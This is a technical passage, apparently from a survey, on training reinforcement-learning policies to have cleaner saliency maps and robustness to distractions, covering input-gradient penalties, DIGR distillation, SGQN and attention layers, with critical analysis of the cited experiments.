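The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the units of the input. Rescaling pixels from 0–255 to 0–1 multiplies the input gradient by 255 and the penalty by about 65,000, so a value of $\lambda$ from one project is of little use in another that scales its inputs differently. Chen and colleagues standardise each input by its running mean and standard deviation, which at least makes the features comparable with each other.

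Ross suggests setting the initial penalty coefficient so that the penalty term and the prediction loss are about equal in size. That works for a classifier, but PPO's loss stays near zero when the advantages are standardised, however well the agent is doing. Comparing the sizes of the two terms' gradients with respect to the network's weights is more informative. Adjusting the coefficient by a factor of two or three at a time is then about right, since a change of no more than tenfold took Chen and colleagues' robot from slightly jittery to sluggish.

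The 97% rule also needs adapting. Returns can be negative, and their zero point is often arbitrary, so measuring the loss as a share of the gap in return between a random policy and the unpenalised one is safer. The acceptable loss also depends on how useful the unpenalised policy is. Even at their smallest $\lambda$, Chen and colleagues kept only 91% of the return, so a 97% rule would have rejected every penalty they tried. They accepted the loss because the unpenalised policy was too jittery to run on a real robot, so its higher return was available only in simulation.

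When $\lambda$ was too large, Ross and Doshi-Velez's classifiers were as accurate on attacked images as on normal ones, because they had largely stopped responding to their input. In a policy, the signs that $\lambda$ is too large are a low return that attacks barely reduce and action probabilities that hardly vary between observations.

The size of the penalty can't be used to choose $\lambda$, because it also falls when a policy saturates. Ross and Doshi-Velez used accuracy under transferred attacks instead. In their SVHN pictures, the gradient maps tended to look clearer at the values of $\lambda$ where this accuracy was higher, though that is a judgement by eye about one kind of network. Someone who wants clearer maps from a policy would do better to compare its gradient map with a perturbation-based map at each $\lambda$, and keep the smallest $\lambda$ at which both maps mark the same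 parts of the observation.

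## Teaching the gradients to match a chosen explanation

A uniform gradient penalty discourages the policy from responding to any input, and only the reward keeps it responding to the inputs that matter. A trainer who already knows that some inputs should not matter can penalise only the gradients for those inputs. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) did this for classifiers, using masks supplied by a person. DIGR, the main version for reinforcement learning, gets its masks from an already trained policy.

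### Masks that a person supplies

The mask $A$ has a 1 for every input feature that should be irrelevant to the prediction and a 0 for every other feature. For one training example with correct label $y$, the loss is

$$-\log \hat y_y + \lambda \sum_d \Big(A_d\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_k \log \hat y_k\Big)^2$$

where $\hat y_k$ is the probability of class $k$. (There is also a small penalty on the size of the weights.) The trainer could instead force the gradients of the relevant inputs to be large. Ross and colleagues decided against this because nobody knows in advance how large they should be, and because even a relevant input should have a small gradient when the network is far from changing its mind.

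If the mask covers every input, the penalty is $K^2$ times the uniform-target penalty from the previous section, where $K$ is the number of classes. With two classes, it is therefore also zero when they are equally likely, so it fails to penalize input gradients there.

The clearest test used handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. When Ross and colleagues masked the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as the network achieves on normal digits.

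They also tried tiny coloured images in which either of two rules gave the right answer, one about the corners and one about the top row. Without a penalty, networks always learned the corner rule. Penalising gradients in the corners made them learn the top-row rule, but this took masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. Fifty masks were enough if every training batch included images with masks. Over a wide range of penalty strengths, the network used a mixture of the two rules, so a moderate penalty can reduce dependence on a bad cue without removing it.

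Validation accuracy is a poor way to choose $\lambda$ here. If the validation images contain the same misleading cue as the training images, a network that exploits the cue will score well on both. Ross and colleagues therefore choose $\lambda$ so that the two loss terms are similar in size. They found that a $\lambda$ that was off by a factor of ten made little difference.

The method can also search for alternative explanations when no mask is available. A researcher trains a network, masks the inputs where its gradients were largest, trains a second network with that mask, and repeats the process. On the grey-square digits, the second network recovered normal accuracy. The researcher still has to examine the resulting networks and decide which one's predictions rest on the best reasons.

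For a policy, a fixed mask works if the irrelevant part of the observation stays in one place, like the score at the top of a game screen. Objects that move need a new mask for every frame, and an agent may see millions of frames. A simulator that tracks each object's position could draw the masks, but someone must still decide which objects are irrelevant.

### DIGR step by step

Distillation with selective Input Gradient Regularization (DIGR) retrains a policy so that its gradient map, which is quick to compute, resembles a perturbation map, which is slow to compute but easier to read. Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2023) give the fullest account in *Achieving efficient interpretability of reinforcement learning via policy distillation*.

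1. Train a teacher policy $\pi_t$ with PPO.
2. Let the teacher act and sample some of its observations. For each pixel $i$, blur the patch around it to get $s'_i$ and compute $D_{KL}(\pi_t(s)\,\|\,\pi_t(s'_i))$. Divide by the largest value in the frame and store the resulting map $B_i(s)$.
3. Give the student policy $\pi_\theta$ random weights and let it act, keeping 10,000 of its observations in a buffer.
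4. Draw stored observations and compute the student's gradient map $G_i(s)$. This is the probability-weighted score $g_i$ from the first section, again divided by its largest value. Average it over the $N$ pixels, counting only those where the teacher's map is at or below a threshold $\tau$:

$$L_{\text{map}} = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\frac1N\sum_i \mathbf 1[B_i(s)\le\tau]\;G_i(s)\Big]$$

5. Draw observations from the buffer and measure how far the student's action probabilities are from the teacher's:

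$$L_{\text{copy}} = \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{KL}(\pi_t(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s))\big]$$

6. Update the student to reduce $L_{\text{map}} + \alpha L_{\text{copy}}$, and go back to step 4 while the student keeps acting.

Step 4 needs the same double backpropagation as an ordinary gradient penalty. The stored maps come from observations the teacher encountered, because blurring every patch of every new frame would slow training. Xing and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because the student ends up behaving like the teacher. This argument is weaker early in training, when the student has random weights and encounters different situations.

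They used $\tau = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$ on all three tasks. They tested other values of $\tau$ on Breakout but report no such test for $\alpha$, so anyone applying the method to a new task should probably tune $\alpha$.

The two losses can pull the weights in opposite directions. Xing and colleagues handle this with PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020. If the two weight gradients $u$ and $v$ have a negative dot product, PCGrad removes from each the part that opposes the other:

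$$u' = u - \frac{u\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v, \qquad v' = v - \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|^2}\,u$$

Suppose the map loss has gradient $u = (1, 0)$ and the copying loss has gradient $v = (-1, 1)$. Their sum is $(0, 1)$, and a small step against it reduces the copying loss but leaves the map loss unchanged. PCGrad changes the gradients to $u' = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $v' = (0, 1)$. A small step against their sum, $(0.5, 1.5)$, reduces both losses.

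Dividing the gradient map by its maximum also prevents the student from reducing the penalty just by becoming more confident, because halving all its gradients leaves the normalised map unchanged. For example, the two-action policy from the previous section, whose log-odds are $3s_1 + 0.2s_2$, has a normalised map of $(1, 0.067)$ at log-odds of both 0.1 and 6.

Training can also lower the score of $s_2$ without making the policy any less dependent on it. If the threshold leaves $s_1$ unpenalised, doubling the student's weight on $s_1$ to 6 halves the score of $s_2$. The copying loss limits this, because a sharper response to $s_1$ changes the action probabilities.

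DIGR and hand-made masks also serve different purposes. Ross and colleagues wanted to correct a network that relied on the wrong features, whereas DIGR treats the features the teacher relies on as the right ones. If the teacher steers by a shadow on the road, blurring the shadow changes its actions, so the shadow scores above the threshold and the student may keep using it. At best, the student's map will show the shadow clearly enough for an engineer to notice. Xing and colleagues point out that an expert's annotations could replace the teacher's maps, but they did not test this.

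### Speed and clarity

Xing and colleagues tested DIGR on three tasks. They stored 1,000 saliency maps for the grid-world task described earlier (in which a red agent fetches a green object), 10,000 for Breakout, and 2,500 for highway driving in the CARLA simulator.

The driving policy receives a 128-by-128-pixel camera image every 0.05 seconds. On one graphics card, computing a blurred-patch map took 0.97 seconds and a gradient map 0.0021 seconds. In the time a blurred-patch map takes, the policy makes about 19 more decisions and a car at 100 km/h travels 27 metres. Computing the 2,500 stored maps at the same rate would take about 40 minutes, but they only need to be computed once.

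This speed matters less when a person reads the maps. Nobody can study 20 heat maps a second, and an engineer investigating a crash can compute blurred-patch maps from the recording afterwards. It would be more useful to a program that monitors the maps and raises an alarm, but Xing and colleagues did not build one.

They measured the quality of the maps on 10,000 grid-world observations. They counted the agent and its target as important and the empty tiles as unimportant. They left out the walls and the two distracting objects because it was uncertain how much these influenced the decision. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen important pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every row below except the last describes maps of the original policy.

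| Map | Saliency on agent and target | Saliency on empty tiles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 56.04 | 278.10 | 0.840 |
| Grad-CAM | 43.12 | 364.97 | 0.686 |
| Guided backpropagation | 82.84 | 35.67 | 0.993 |
| Guided backpropagation, averaged over noisy copies | 83.05 | 84.76 | 0.991 |
| Blurred patches | 86.11 | 77.81 | 0.989 |
| Plain gradient after DIGR | 72.52 | 0.00 | 0.997 |

DIGR has the highest AUC, well above that of the original policy's plain gradient. But guided backpropagation came within 0.004 of DIGR's AUC without any retraining, and it also needs only one backward pass. Few people would train a second policy for that difference if AUC were all that mattered.

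The high score of guided backpropagation also casts doubt on the test. Critics suspect that the method outlines objects regardless of what the network has learned. In this test, a method that only highlighted coloured objects on a black floor would score almost perfectly, since the important pixels are all coloured and the unimportant ones are all black. A map that wrongly highlighted the yellow distractor would score no lower, because distractor pixels aren't scored. Yet an engineer would most want to know whether the policy is responding to the distractors.

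DIGR has a further advantage in this test. Its training loss penalises saliency wherever the teacher's map is low, which includes most of the empty floor, and the test gives better scores for low saliency there. The score of 0.00 shows that the optimisation worked, but it is weak evidence that the new policy is easier to understand. The student even scores better than the blurred-patch maps it learned from, probably because the threshold treats those maps' faint scores as zero.

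The remaining evidence is visual. On Breakout, the student's maps highlight mainly the paddle and the ball. On the highway, they highlight nearby cars and sometimes the kerb, whereas the original policy's gradient maps all show a similar blob in the middle of the image. Xing and colleagues did not test with users whether these maps help people predict what the policy will do.

A more basic problem is that the student's gradient map is trained to match an explanation of the teacher, which is a different network. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that two classifiers can give identical outputs on all realistic data while having almost completely different gradient maps. So the student could copy the teacher's actions and have a tidy map while depending on something the map doesn't show. An obvious check is to blur patches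 of the student's own observations and compare the result with its gradient map. Xing and colleagues compare the student's gradient map only with the teacher's blurred-patch maps.

### How much do the teacher's maps contribute?

On Breakout, Xing and colleagues also tried thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The total saliency fell as the threshold rose, but the maps kept a similar shape, except that the paddle became fainter at 0.9, where the loss penalises almost every pixel. Xing and colleagues conclude that DIGR is not very sensitive to the threshold.

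The result may also mean that the teacher's maps matter less than the method's description suggests. When the loss covers nearly every pixel, it is close to the average of the gradient map divided by its maximum. That value is small whenever a few pixels dominate, so the loss rewards any sparse map. The copying loss then determines which pixels stay bright, because the student can't play without responding to the ball. If that is what happened, a trainer could skip the blurred-patch maps, which are slow to compute, and penalise the normalised gradient everywhere while distilling. Xing and colleagues don't report this experiment, though it would be easy to run.

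The fainter paddle is also a reason for caution. The teacher needs its paddle's position to play, and a student that copies it well presumably does too. Either the student at the 0.9 threshold still plays well and its map understates the paddle's importance because of a setting the trainer chose, or it plays badly because the threshold has damaged the policy. The paper doesn't show which, because it gives maps for each threshold but no returns.

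They also trained a deeper student, with five convolutional layers instead of three, from the same Breakout teacher. Its maps were similar and showed finer detail, so the student doesn't have to share the teacher's architecture.

### Return and robustness

The teachers were competent. The grid-world policy always succeeded, the Breakout policy averaged 320 points, and the driving policy learned to steer around other cars. The students' training curves rise to about the same level on all three tasks, so DIGR doesn't seem to reduce return much, at least on tasks of this difficulty.

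Return needs measuring directly, because even close agreement with the teacher guarantees little. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) proves a bound for a deterministic student and a teacher that always takes its most probable action. If the two disagree on a share $\epsilon$ of the observations that the teacher meets (with earlier ones counting for more), the student loses at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

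in return, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward. Any two policies differ by at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ anyway, so the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is smaller than $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the student must match the teacher on more than 99% of observations. For the driving task, where Xing and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.999$, it would have to be more than 99.9%.

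Xing and colleagues then attacked the grid-world and driving policies with FGSM, PGD, MI-FGSM and maximum action difference. MI-FGSM repeats the FGSM step with momentum, so that earlier gradients keep influencing the direction. Maximum action difference searches for the perturbation that changes the policy's action probabilities the most. DIGR students kept much more of their return than the original policies under all four attacks. Students trained by distillation alone were only slightly more robust than the originals, so the gradient term must be responsible for most of the gain.

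The gain is plausible because FGSM benefits from small gradients spread over many pixels, and in the table above DIGR reduced total normalised saliency on the agent, target and floor from about 334 to 73. If the largest gradient stayed the same, an attack on those pixels would lose nearly four-fifths of its first-order effect.

But all four attacks use the gradient of the policy under attack, and DIGR trains the policy to have small gradients nearly everywhere, so the attacks could be failing because of gradient masking. The results would be more convincing with an attack built on a different policy or one that searches without gradients, but Xing and colleagues report neither. They also didn't compare DIGR with a student trained under an ordinary gradient penalty, so it isn't clear that choosing which pixels to penalise adds any robustness.

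As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published code for DIGR or an independent replication of it. The favourable results all come from one group and three fairly simple tasks.

### What the gradient map misses when two actions are tied

Recall that DIGR's map formula gives a score of zero to a pixel that only shifts probability between two equally likely actions. Xing and colleagues don't discuss this flaw, but a short calculation shows how misleading it can make a map. With two actions of probability $p$ and $1-p$, the sum inside the formula is

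$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\frac{\partial\pi(a|s)}{\partial s_i} = p\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial s_i} - (1-p)\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial s_i} = (2p-1)\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial s_i}$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is zero for every pixel, even though the choice is most sensitive there. If $w_i$ is the derivative of the log-odds with respect to $s_i$, then $\partial p/\partial s_i = p(1-p)w_i$, and $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$. The table gives both quantities as multiples of $|w_i|$.

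| Probability of the first action | How strongly the pixel shifts it | Map score before normalising |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.250 | 0.005 |
| 0.79 | 0.166 | 0.096 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

With only two actions, dividing by the maximum hides the problem except at an exact tie, because the factor $2p-1$ is the same for every pixel and cancels. With three actions it doesn't cancel. Suppose that a driving policy is about to swerve around a truck and gives 49% to left, 49% to right and 2% to staying in lane. A pixel on the truck shifts probability from right to left at a rate of 0.25. Its score is

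$$|0.49\times0.25 - 0.49\times0.25| = 0$$

A pixel in the sky raises the probability of staying in lane at a rate of 0.01, taking half from each of the other two actions. Its score is

$$|0.02\times0.01 - 0.49\times0.005 - 0.49\times0.005| = 0.0047$$

After normalisation, the sky pixel scores 1 and the truck pixel scores 0, although the truck pixel affects the action probabilities 25 times as strongly. An engineer who used these scores to find out why the car swerved left would therefore get the wrong answer.

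The same flaw affects training. If an irrelevant pixel shifts probability only between tied actions, its gradient score is zero, so the DIGR loss can't remove the policy's dependence on that pixel.

Some ties are harmless. In Breakout, the paddle's direction hardly matters while the ball is far away. Where ties do matter, the diagonal of the Fisher information from the previous section is a better map. In the truck example, it gives the truck pixel about 50 times the score of the sky pixel. A trainer could also use it in DIGR's loss, which would take one backward pass per action.

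### Explanations from people, other models and other agents

A student that copies its teacher's outputs may still rely on different parts of the input. *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (2026) offers some evidence of this in image recognition. It compares how important each patch of an image is to the teacher and to several students. The correlation with the teacher varied considerably between students, and was much higher for the paper's own method, SubDistill, than for the others. The same comparison would be easy to run on policies.

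Some researchers take the target explanation from people. *GABRIL* (2025) trains a policy to imitate recorded human play and also records where the players look. An extra loss pushes the activations of the last convolutional layer towards those places. This is meant to stop the policy from learning a false cue, such as a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. *GABRIL* notes that experts sometimes look at distractions. It also warns against optimising for robustness alone, since a policy that always gives the same output is perfectly robust to false cues but useless.

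*AutoFocus-IL* (2025) replaces the human gaze with a saliency map from a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text. The loss for imitating the expert's action $a_t$ on image $o_t$ is

$$L_{BC}(\pi, o_t, a_t) + \lambda\,\big\|(1-g_t)\odot\psi^2(o_t)\big\|_2$$

where $L_{BC}$ is the ordinary imitation loss, $g_t$ is the saliency map and $\psi(o_t)$ is the network's activations, stretched to the size of the image. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The second term penalises activity outside the marked area, and the policy needs no saliency map once training is over.

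Penalising activations takes less compute than penalising gradients because it needs no second derivatives, but it is a looser constraint. A unit in a late convolutional layer takes input from a wide area of the image, so a unit inside the marked area can still respond to something outside it. Strong activity also doesn't prove that the action depends on the unit, since later layers may not use its output.

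A similar method exists for language models. When a language model produces a word, its attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier part of the text. *Reinforced Attention Learning* (2026) proposes training a student model to match a teacher's attention weights as well as its output probabilities, on text that the student generates. The student is therefore corrected on its own mistakes, as in DIGR. The stated goal is for the student to use the same evidence as the teacher, which assumes that attention weights show what evidence a model uses.

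In *Distilling Gaming Strategy through Explainability in Tetris*, Lagiokapa, Loupas and colleagues (2025) asked whether changing an agent's explanations would change how it plays. They produced the explanations with LIME, which alters the input many times and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. The agents' input was only four numbers, such as the height of the stack and the number of holes in it, and LIME gave each number a score. The researchers trained a teacher and a control agent in the same way. A "convergent" agent had an extra loss equal to the squared difference $L_E$ between its scores and the teacher's. A "divergent" agent had the extra loss $1/(L_E + \varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant, so it was penalised for having scores similar to the teacher's.

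Anyone copying this design should check that the extra loss affects the weights. Standard LIME software returns plain numbers, and a loss computed from them has no gradient, so the linear fit has to be part of the calculation that the training software differentiates. Lagiokapa and colleagues don't explain how they did this.

All four agents then played 3,000 games from the same starting boards with the same pieces. The table gives the t-statistic for the teacher minus each other agent. A value further from zero means a more consistent difference.

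| Measure | Control | Divergent | Convergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often a move clears several lines | −58.66 | −56.39 | −32.90 |
| Holes | 17.82 | −6.42 | 13.59 |
| Unevenness of the surface | −27.57 | −8.30 | −37.92 |
| Height of the stack | −4.41 | −27.75 | −2.30 |
| Score per move | −42.03 | −38.50 | −25.99 |

Lagiokapa and colleagues conclude that the extra losses changed the agents' strategies, making the divergent agent aggressive and the convergent one more like the teacher. Their control agent's results undermine this conclusion. It had no extra loss, yet it differed from the teacher at least as consistently as the divergent agent did on clearing several lines at once, which they treat as the main sign of aggression. The divergent agent was also the closest of the three to the teacher on holes and unevenness. Its much taller stacks might be due to the loss or to chance.

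Nearly all the p-values are below 0.001, but they only show that these four networks play differently. With one network per condition, they can't show that the extra loss caused the difference. That would take several agents per condition, trained with different random seeds, and a comparison between the conditions. The same applies to DIGR, because two PPO policies trained with different seeds may have different saliency maps. A trainer needs to know how much those maps differ before attributing a change in them to a new loss.

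## Making the agent rely on a small part of the image

DIGR takes its list of important pixels from a trained teacher, but an agent can also identify important pixels itself while it learns. Some methods use the agent's own saliency map for this. Others add an *attention layer*, which multiplies the features from each region of the image by a learned weight. Both are meant to make the agent ignore most of the image, so that a few pixels explain its decisions and changes in the background don't affect them.

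### Saliency-guided training

The use of saliency maps as masks comes from work on classifiers. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, rank the input features by their gradients and replace the lowest-ranked $k$ with random values. They then train the network to give the same class probabilities $f$ for the altered input $\tilde x$ as for the original $x$:

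$$L(f(x), y) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde x)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy. Unlike Ross and colleagues' masks, this method doesn't require anyone to mark the irrelevant features by hand. The gradient only selects which features to replace, so training needs no second derivatives. Training is still slow, though. On the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, a run went from about 47 minutes to 155, and memory use doubled. Setting $\lambda = 1$ worked in all the experiments, but the right $k$ depends on how much of the input is irrelevant.

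An implementation should rank the gradients by absolute value. The printed formula ranks signed values, so it would first replace the features with strongly negative gradients, although these are as informative as features with strongly positive gradients.

To test the maps, Ismail and colleagues painted the highest-scoring pixels of handwritten digits black and measured how fast accuracy fell. It fell faster after saliency-guided training, whichever gradient method they used to rank the pixels. Black is the normal background in these images, so the altered digits still looked fairly ordinary. Filling the pixels with the average grey gave a different curve, and they warn that such tests may be unreliable when images have no natural blank colour. A faster fall also has a downside, because the network has fewer other cues to use if something hides the important ones.

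### SGQN step by step

*Look where you look!* (Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues, 2022) brought the idea to reinforcement learning with saliency-guided Q-networks (SGQN), which build on SAC. An encoder $f$ turns the image into features, which feed a policy head, a value head $Q$ and a decoder $D$ that predicts a mask.

1. Draw a batch of stored observations $s$ and actions $a$.
2. Use guided backpropagation to score how much each pixel affects $Q(f(s),a)$.
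3. Make a mask $m$ that is 1 for the top-scoring pixels and 0 elsewhere. Bertoin and colleagues kept the top 5% in three tasks and the top 2% in two.
4. Black out everything outside the mask and compute the value again. The *consistency loss* is the squared change:

$$L_C = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\big(Q(f(s),a) - Q(f(s\odot m),a)\big)^2\Big]$$

5. Update the critic to reduce $L_Q + \lambda L_C$, where $L_Q$ is SAC's usual critic loss. It measures how far $Q$ is from the reward plus the discounted value of the next observation.
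6. Update the policy as in ordinary SAC.
7. On every second step, blend the image with a random photograph to get $\tau(s)$, and train the encoder and decoder to predict the original image's mask from it:

$$L_{SL} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\text{BCE}\big(D(f(\tau(s)),a),\; m\big)\Big]$$

BCE is the binary cross-entropy, which treats each pixel as a separate yes-or-no prediction. The paper's own formula for $L_C$ omits the encoder from the second term, presumably by mistake. The paper gives no value for $\lambda$, so a user has to look for it in the published code.

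$L_C$ and a uniform gradient penalty differ in which weights they shrink most. Suppose $Q = 3s_1 + 0.2s_2$ and the mask keeps only $s_1$. Then $L_C = (0.2s_2)^2$, which shrinks the weight on $s_2$ and leaves the weight on $s_1$ alone. A uniform penalty would push hardest on the weight on $s_1$, which the agent needs.

### Results on unfamiliar backgrounds

Bertoin and colleagues trained agents on five simulated control tasks, such as walking and balancing a pole, for 500,000 steps against a fixed, plain background. They then tested the agents without further training. In the easy test, a video replaces the background. In the hard test, the video also replaces the ground and shadows. The table gives the average return over the five tasks, each with five repetitions. The four methods between SAC and SGQN are versions of SAC that also train on altered images.

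| Method | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 286 | 125 |
| DrQ | 622 | 129 |
| RAD | 568 | 119 |
| SODA | 836 | 430 |
| SVEA | 836 | 468 |
| SGQN | 906 | 748 |

SGQN scored highest on every hard test, by 14% to 166%. The easy tests left less room for improvement, and on Walker stand SGQN scored slightly below SVEA (955 against 966). In training on Cartpole, it did no better than plain SAC (839 against 850).

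The ablation shows what each loss contributes.

| Agent | Training | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| SAC with consistency loss | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| SAC with mask prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| SGQN (both) | 938 | 906 | 747 |

On the hard test, each loss adds about 240 points by itself and the two together add 621, so they seem to reinforce each other. In training, mask prediction alone does as well as both. Mask prediction triples the training time from about 5 hours to 15, the same as SODA and SVEA. The consistency loss adds little time, so someone with limited compute could use it alone.

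The two tables give different averages for SAC on the easy test because they use different baselines for the Finger spin task. SAC scores 206 on the easy test and 13 on the hard one in the main comparison, but 382 and 20 in the ablation. The ranking of the methods is the same with either baseline, but the absolute scores are a better guide than the percentages. The ablation reports a gain of 4,010% on the hard version of Finger spin, which would be over 6,200% from the other baseline, and it lists a rise from 284 to 755 as "−8%".

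The share of pixels to keep also has to be chosen carefully. Bertoin and colleagues chose it by looking at sample masks, so their method relies partly on a person's judgment of what matters. Keeping 5% of pixels instead of 2% cut the hard score on Cartpole from 569 to 457 but barely changed it on Ball in cup.

Bertoin and colleagues also tested SGQN on two robot-arm tasks, changing the colours and textures of the table and background for the tests. When the arm had to reach for a disc, SGQN averaged 24.9 over three tests and the next best method averaged −6.1. When it had to put a peg in a box, SGQN did best in two of the tests but scored −72.0 in the other, below even plain SAC. They suggest that the colours and textures in that test were especially difficult. An agent that relies on a small part of the image may also have little other information to use if that part is the wrong one. A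 saliency map from the failed test could help show whether this happened, but they show maps only for the reaching task.

Quintin, who reviewed the paper on the Alignment Forum, suspected a confounder because the gains were so large. *A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA*, which he covers in the same review, gives a reason for caution. It tested methods that use human attention maps to train networks to answer questions about pictures, and found that random maps helped about as much as human ones. Quintin's best guess is that the random maps worked by reducing the input gradient in general, much like a uniform gradient penalty.

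SGQN resembles SODA and SVEA combined, but Bertoin and colleagues showed that combining them does not fully explain its performance, since the combination averaged only 401 on the hard test. They did not test incorrect masks. A good control would give each frame the mask from a different frame, which has a realistic size and shape but marks the wrong place. If an agent trained this way did nearly as well, the benefit would have little to do with finding the right pixels.

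### If the early maps are wrong

SGQN uses its saliency maps from the first steps of training, before the network has learned anything. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no reason to expect these early maps to mark the right pixels. They argue that the method can recover because early masks are probably scattered at random and neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so enough of the image remains to estimate the value. $L_Q$ also still trains the network to predict accurately from the full image.

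This is plausible for large objects but less so for small ones. A random 5% mask keeps at least one pixel of a 30-pixel object about 79% of the time, but only about 19% of the time for a four-pixel ball. When the mask misses the ball, $L_C$ discourages the critic from responding to it.

$L_Q$ also can't correct the mask when two cues are equally good in training. Suppose that $s_1$ is a robot's leg, $s_2$ is its shadow, and the two always have the same value. Then $L_Q$ depends only on the sum of their weights. If the weights start at 0.1 and 0.2, the mask keeps the shadow, $L_C$ shrinks the weight on the leg, and the shadow ends up with all the weight. The agent then does well only while the lighting stays the same. SGQN's high scores on the hard test, which removes shadows, suggest that this didn't happen much in those five tasks, though a plain background offers few false cues.

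A trainer can check for the problem by saving masks throughout training for several random seeds. The assumption has failed if runs whose early masks missed an important object end with masks that still miss it, or with lower returns. The trainer can also switch on $L_C$ only after the critic has learned to predict values reasonably well. If the delay changes the final masks or improves the return, the early maps were harmful. Bertoin and colleagues report neither check.

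*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses maps to track what agents attend to during training. In a simulated button-pressing task, agents relied more on their own joint positions than on the image. When the buttons moved, agents relied significantly more on the image. With fixed buttons, an agent can presumably memorise where to reach, and this would not be apparent from its score.

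### What SGQN's maps explain

SGQN's map marks the pixels that most affect the critic's output, but the policy head chooses the action. Although the critic and policy head share an encoder, no loss requires the policy head to rely on the marked pixels. A pixel may also score highly without affecting which action is best, as with any gradient of $Q$.

Even when the consistency loss is low, the critic may still use the rest of the image. The agent computes the mask from the full image, so the mask's outline can itself reveal the robot's posture. The critic might learn to rely on that outline in masked images and on other cues in complete ones.

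Bertoin and colleagues call SGQN interpretable by design because the decoder predicts the mask in the same forward pass as the action. The explanation therefore takes almost no extra computation, and in their example from the hard test the prediction looks close to the actual map. But that map describes the critic, so an engineer would want to check the prediction against the policy before relying on it.

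Because training optimises the guided-backpropagation maps, they took the useful precaution of also inspecting maps from two other methods, including occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures the change in output. These maps also fell mainly on the relevant objects, though this check too was only by eye. Xing and colleagues made no such check of DIGR's student.

### Later uses of the mask

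*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on SGQN. Its method computes masks for both original and altered images and applies the consistency loss to both. It also adds a module to keep the policy consistent, which SGQN does not do.

Other work uses masks to help a network learn how the environment behaves. In *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, a *forward model* predicts the features of the next observation from the masked observation and the action. An *inverse model* predicts which action led from the masked observation to the next one. Neither model needs a reward, so an agent can learn from them before it has a task.

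Inverse and forward models depend on different pixels. An inverse model needs information about what the agent's actions change, such as its own legs, but does not need a traffic light that changes by itself. A forward model needs anything that affects the next observation, which may include scenery irrelevant to the task. A pixel can therefore be relevant to the dynamics without being relevant to the decision.

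*DeGuV* (2025) trains a robot agent to learn a mask that erases distracting pixels. The agent probably learns to erase them because it trains on altered images, where irrelevant pixels vary at random and make the value harder to learn. The paper instead argues that training the critic to predict values accurately teaches the agent to mask distractions, because they do not affect the best possible $Q$. But a mask that keeps every pixel also permits the best possible $Q$, so accuracy alone gives no reason to erase harmless pixels.

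### Attention layers trained with the agent

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, added attention to Rainbow, an agent that learns action values and combines several improvements to earlier algorithms. They called the result region-sensitive Rainbow. Its convolutional layers turn the 84-by-84-pixel game frames into a 7-by-7 grid of features $I$. A small network gives each cell of the grid a score, and a softmax or sigmoid function turns the scores into a map of weights $P_n$. The agent then estimates action values from

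$$F = \sum_{n=1}^{N} P_n \odot I$$

where $N$ is the number of maps. The game's rewards are the only training signal.

When the agent had two maps, one usually followed the player's character and the other followed whatever else was important at the time. In the racing game Enduro, the second map tracked the cars ahead. When smog hid them, the map shifted to empty fields and the agent sometimes crashed. Yang and colleagues suggest that it crashed because it had lost track of the cars.

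To make their pictures, Yang and colleagues differentiate the highest attention score with respect to the input and highlight every pixel with a non-zero gradient. They say that simply enlarging the 7-by-7 map and laying it over the screen locates objects very inaccurately. The convolutional filter sizes imply that each cell of the map draws on a block of 36 by 36 pixels, which is 18% of the frame. The highlighting shows which pixels could affect the highest attention score, but not which pixels affect the action values.

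Region-sensitive Rainbow beat Yang and colleagues' own version of plain Rainbow in seven of eight games and tied in Pong. The largest gain was in Space Invaders, where the score rose 555%, from 3,001 to 19,670. But the published Rainbow score for that game was 18,789, and the gain over that score is 5%. Yang and colleagues also used softmax in some games and sigmoid in others, a choice that plain Rainbow doesn't have.

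The improvement didn't carry over to PPO. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) trained five agents per game with Yang and colleagues' module and two designs of their own. One adds attention to the standard network and produces coarse maps. The other produces sharp maps because each of its cells covers a smaller area of the image. The table shows average scores.

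| Game | PPO without attention | Yang and colleagues' module | Coarse maps | Sharp maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,949 | 583 | 6,634 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 605 | 624 | 532 |
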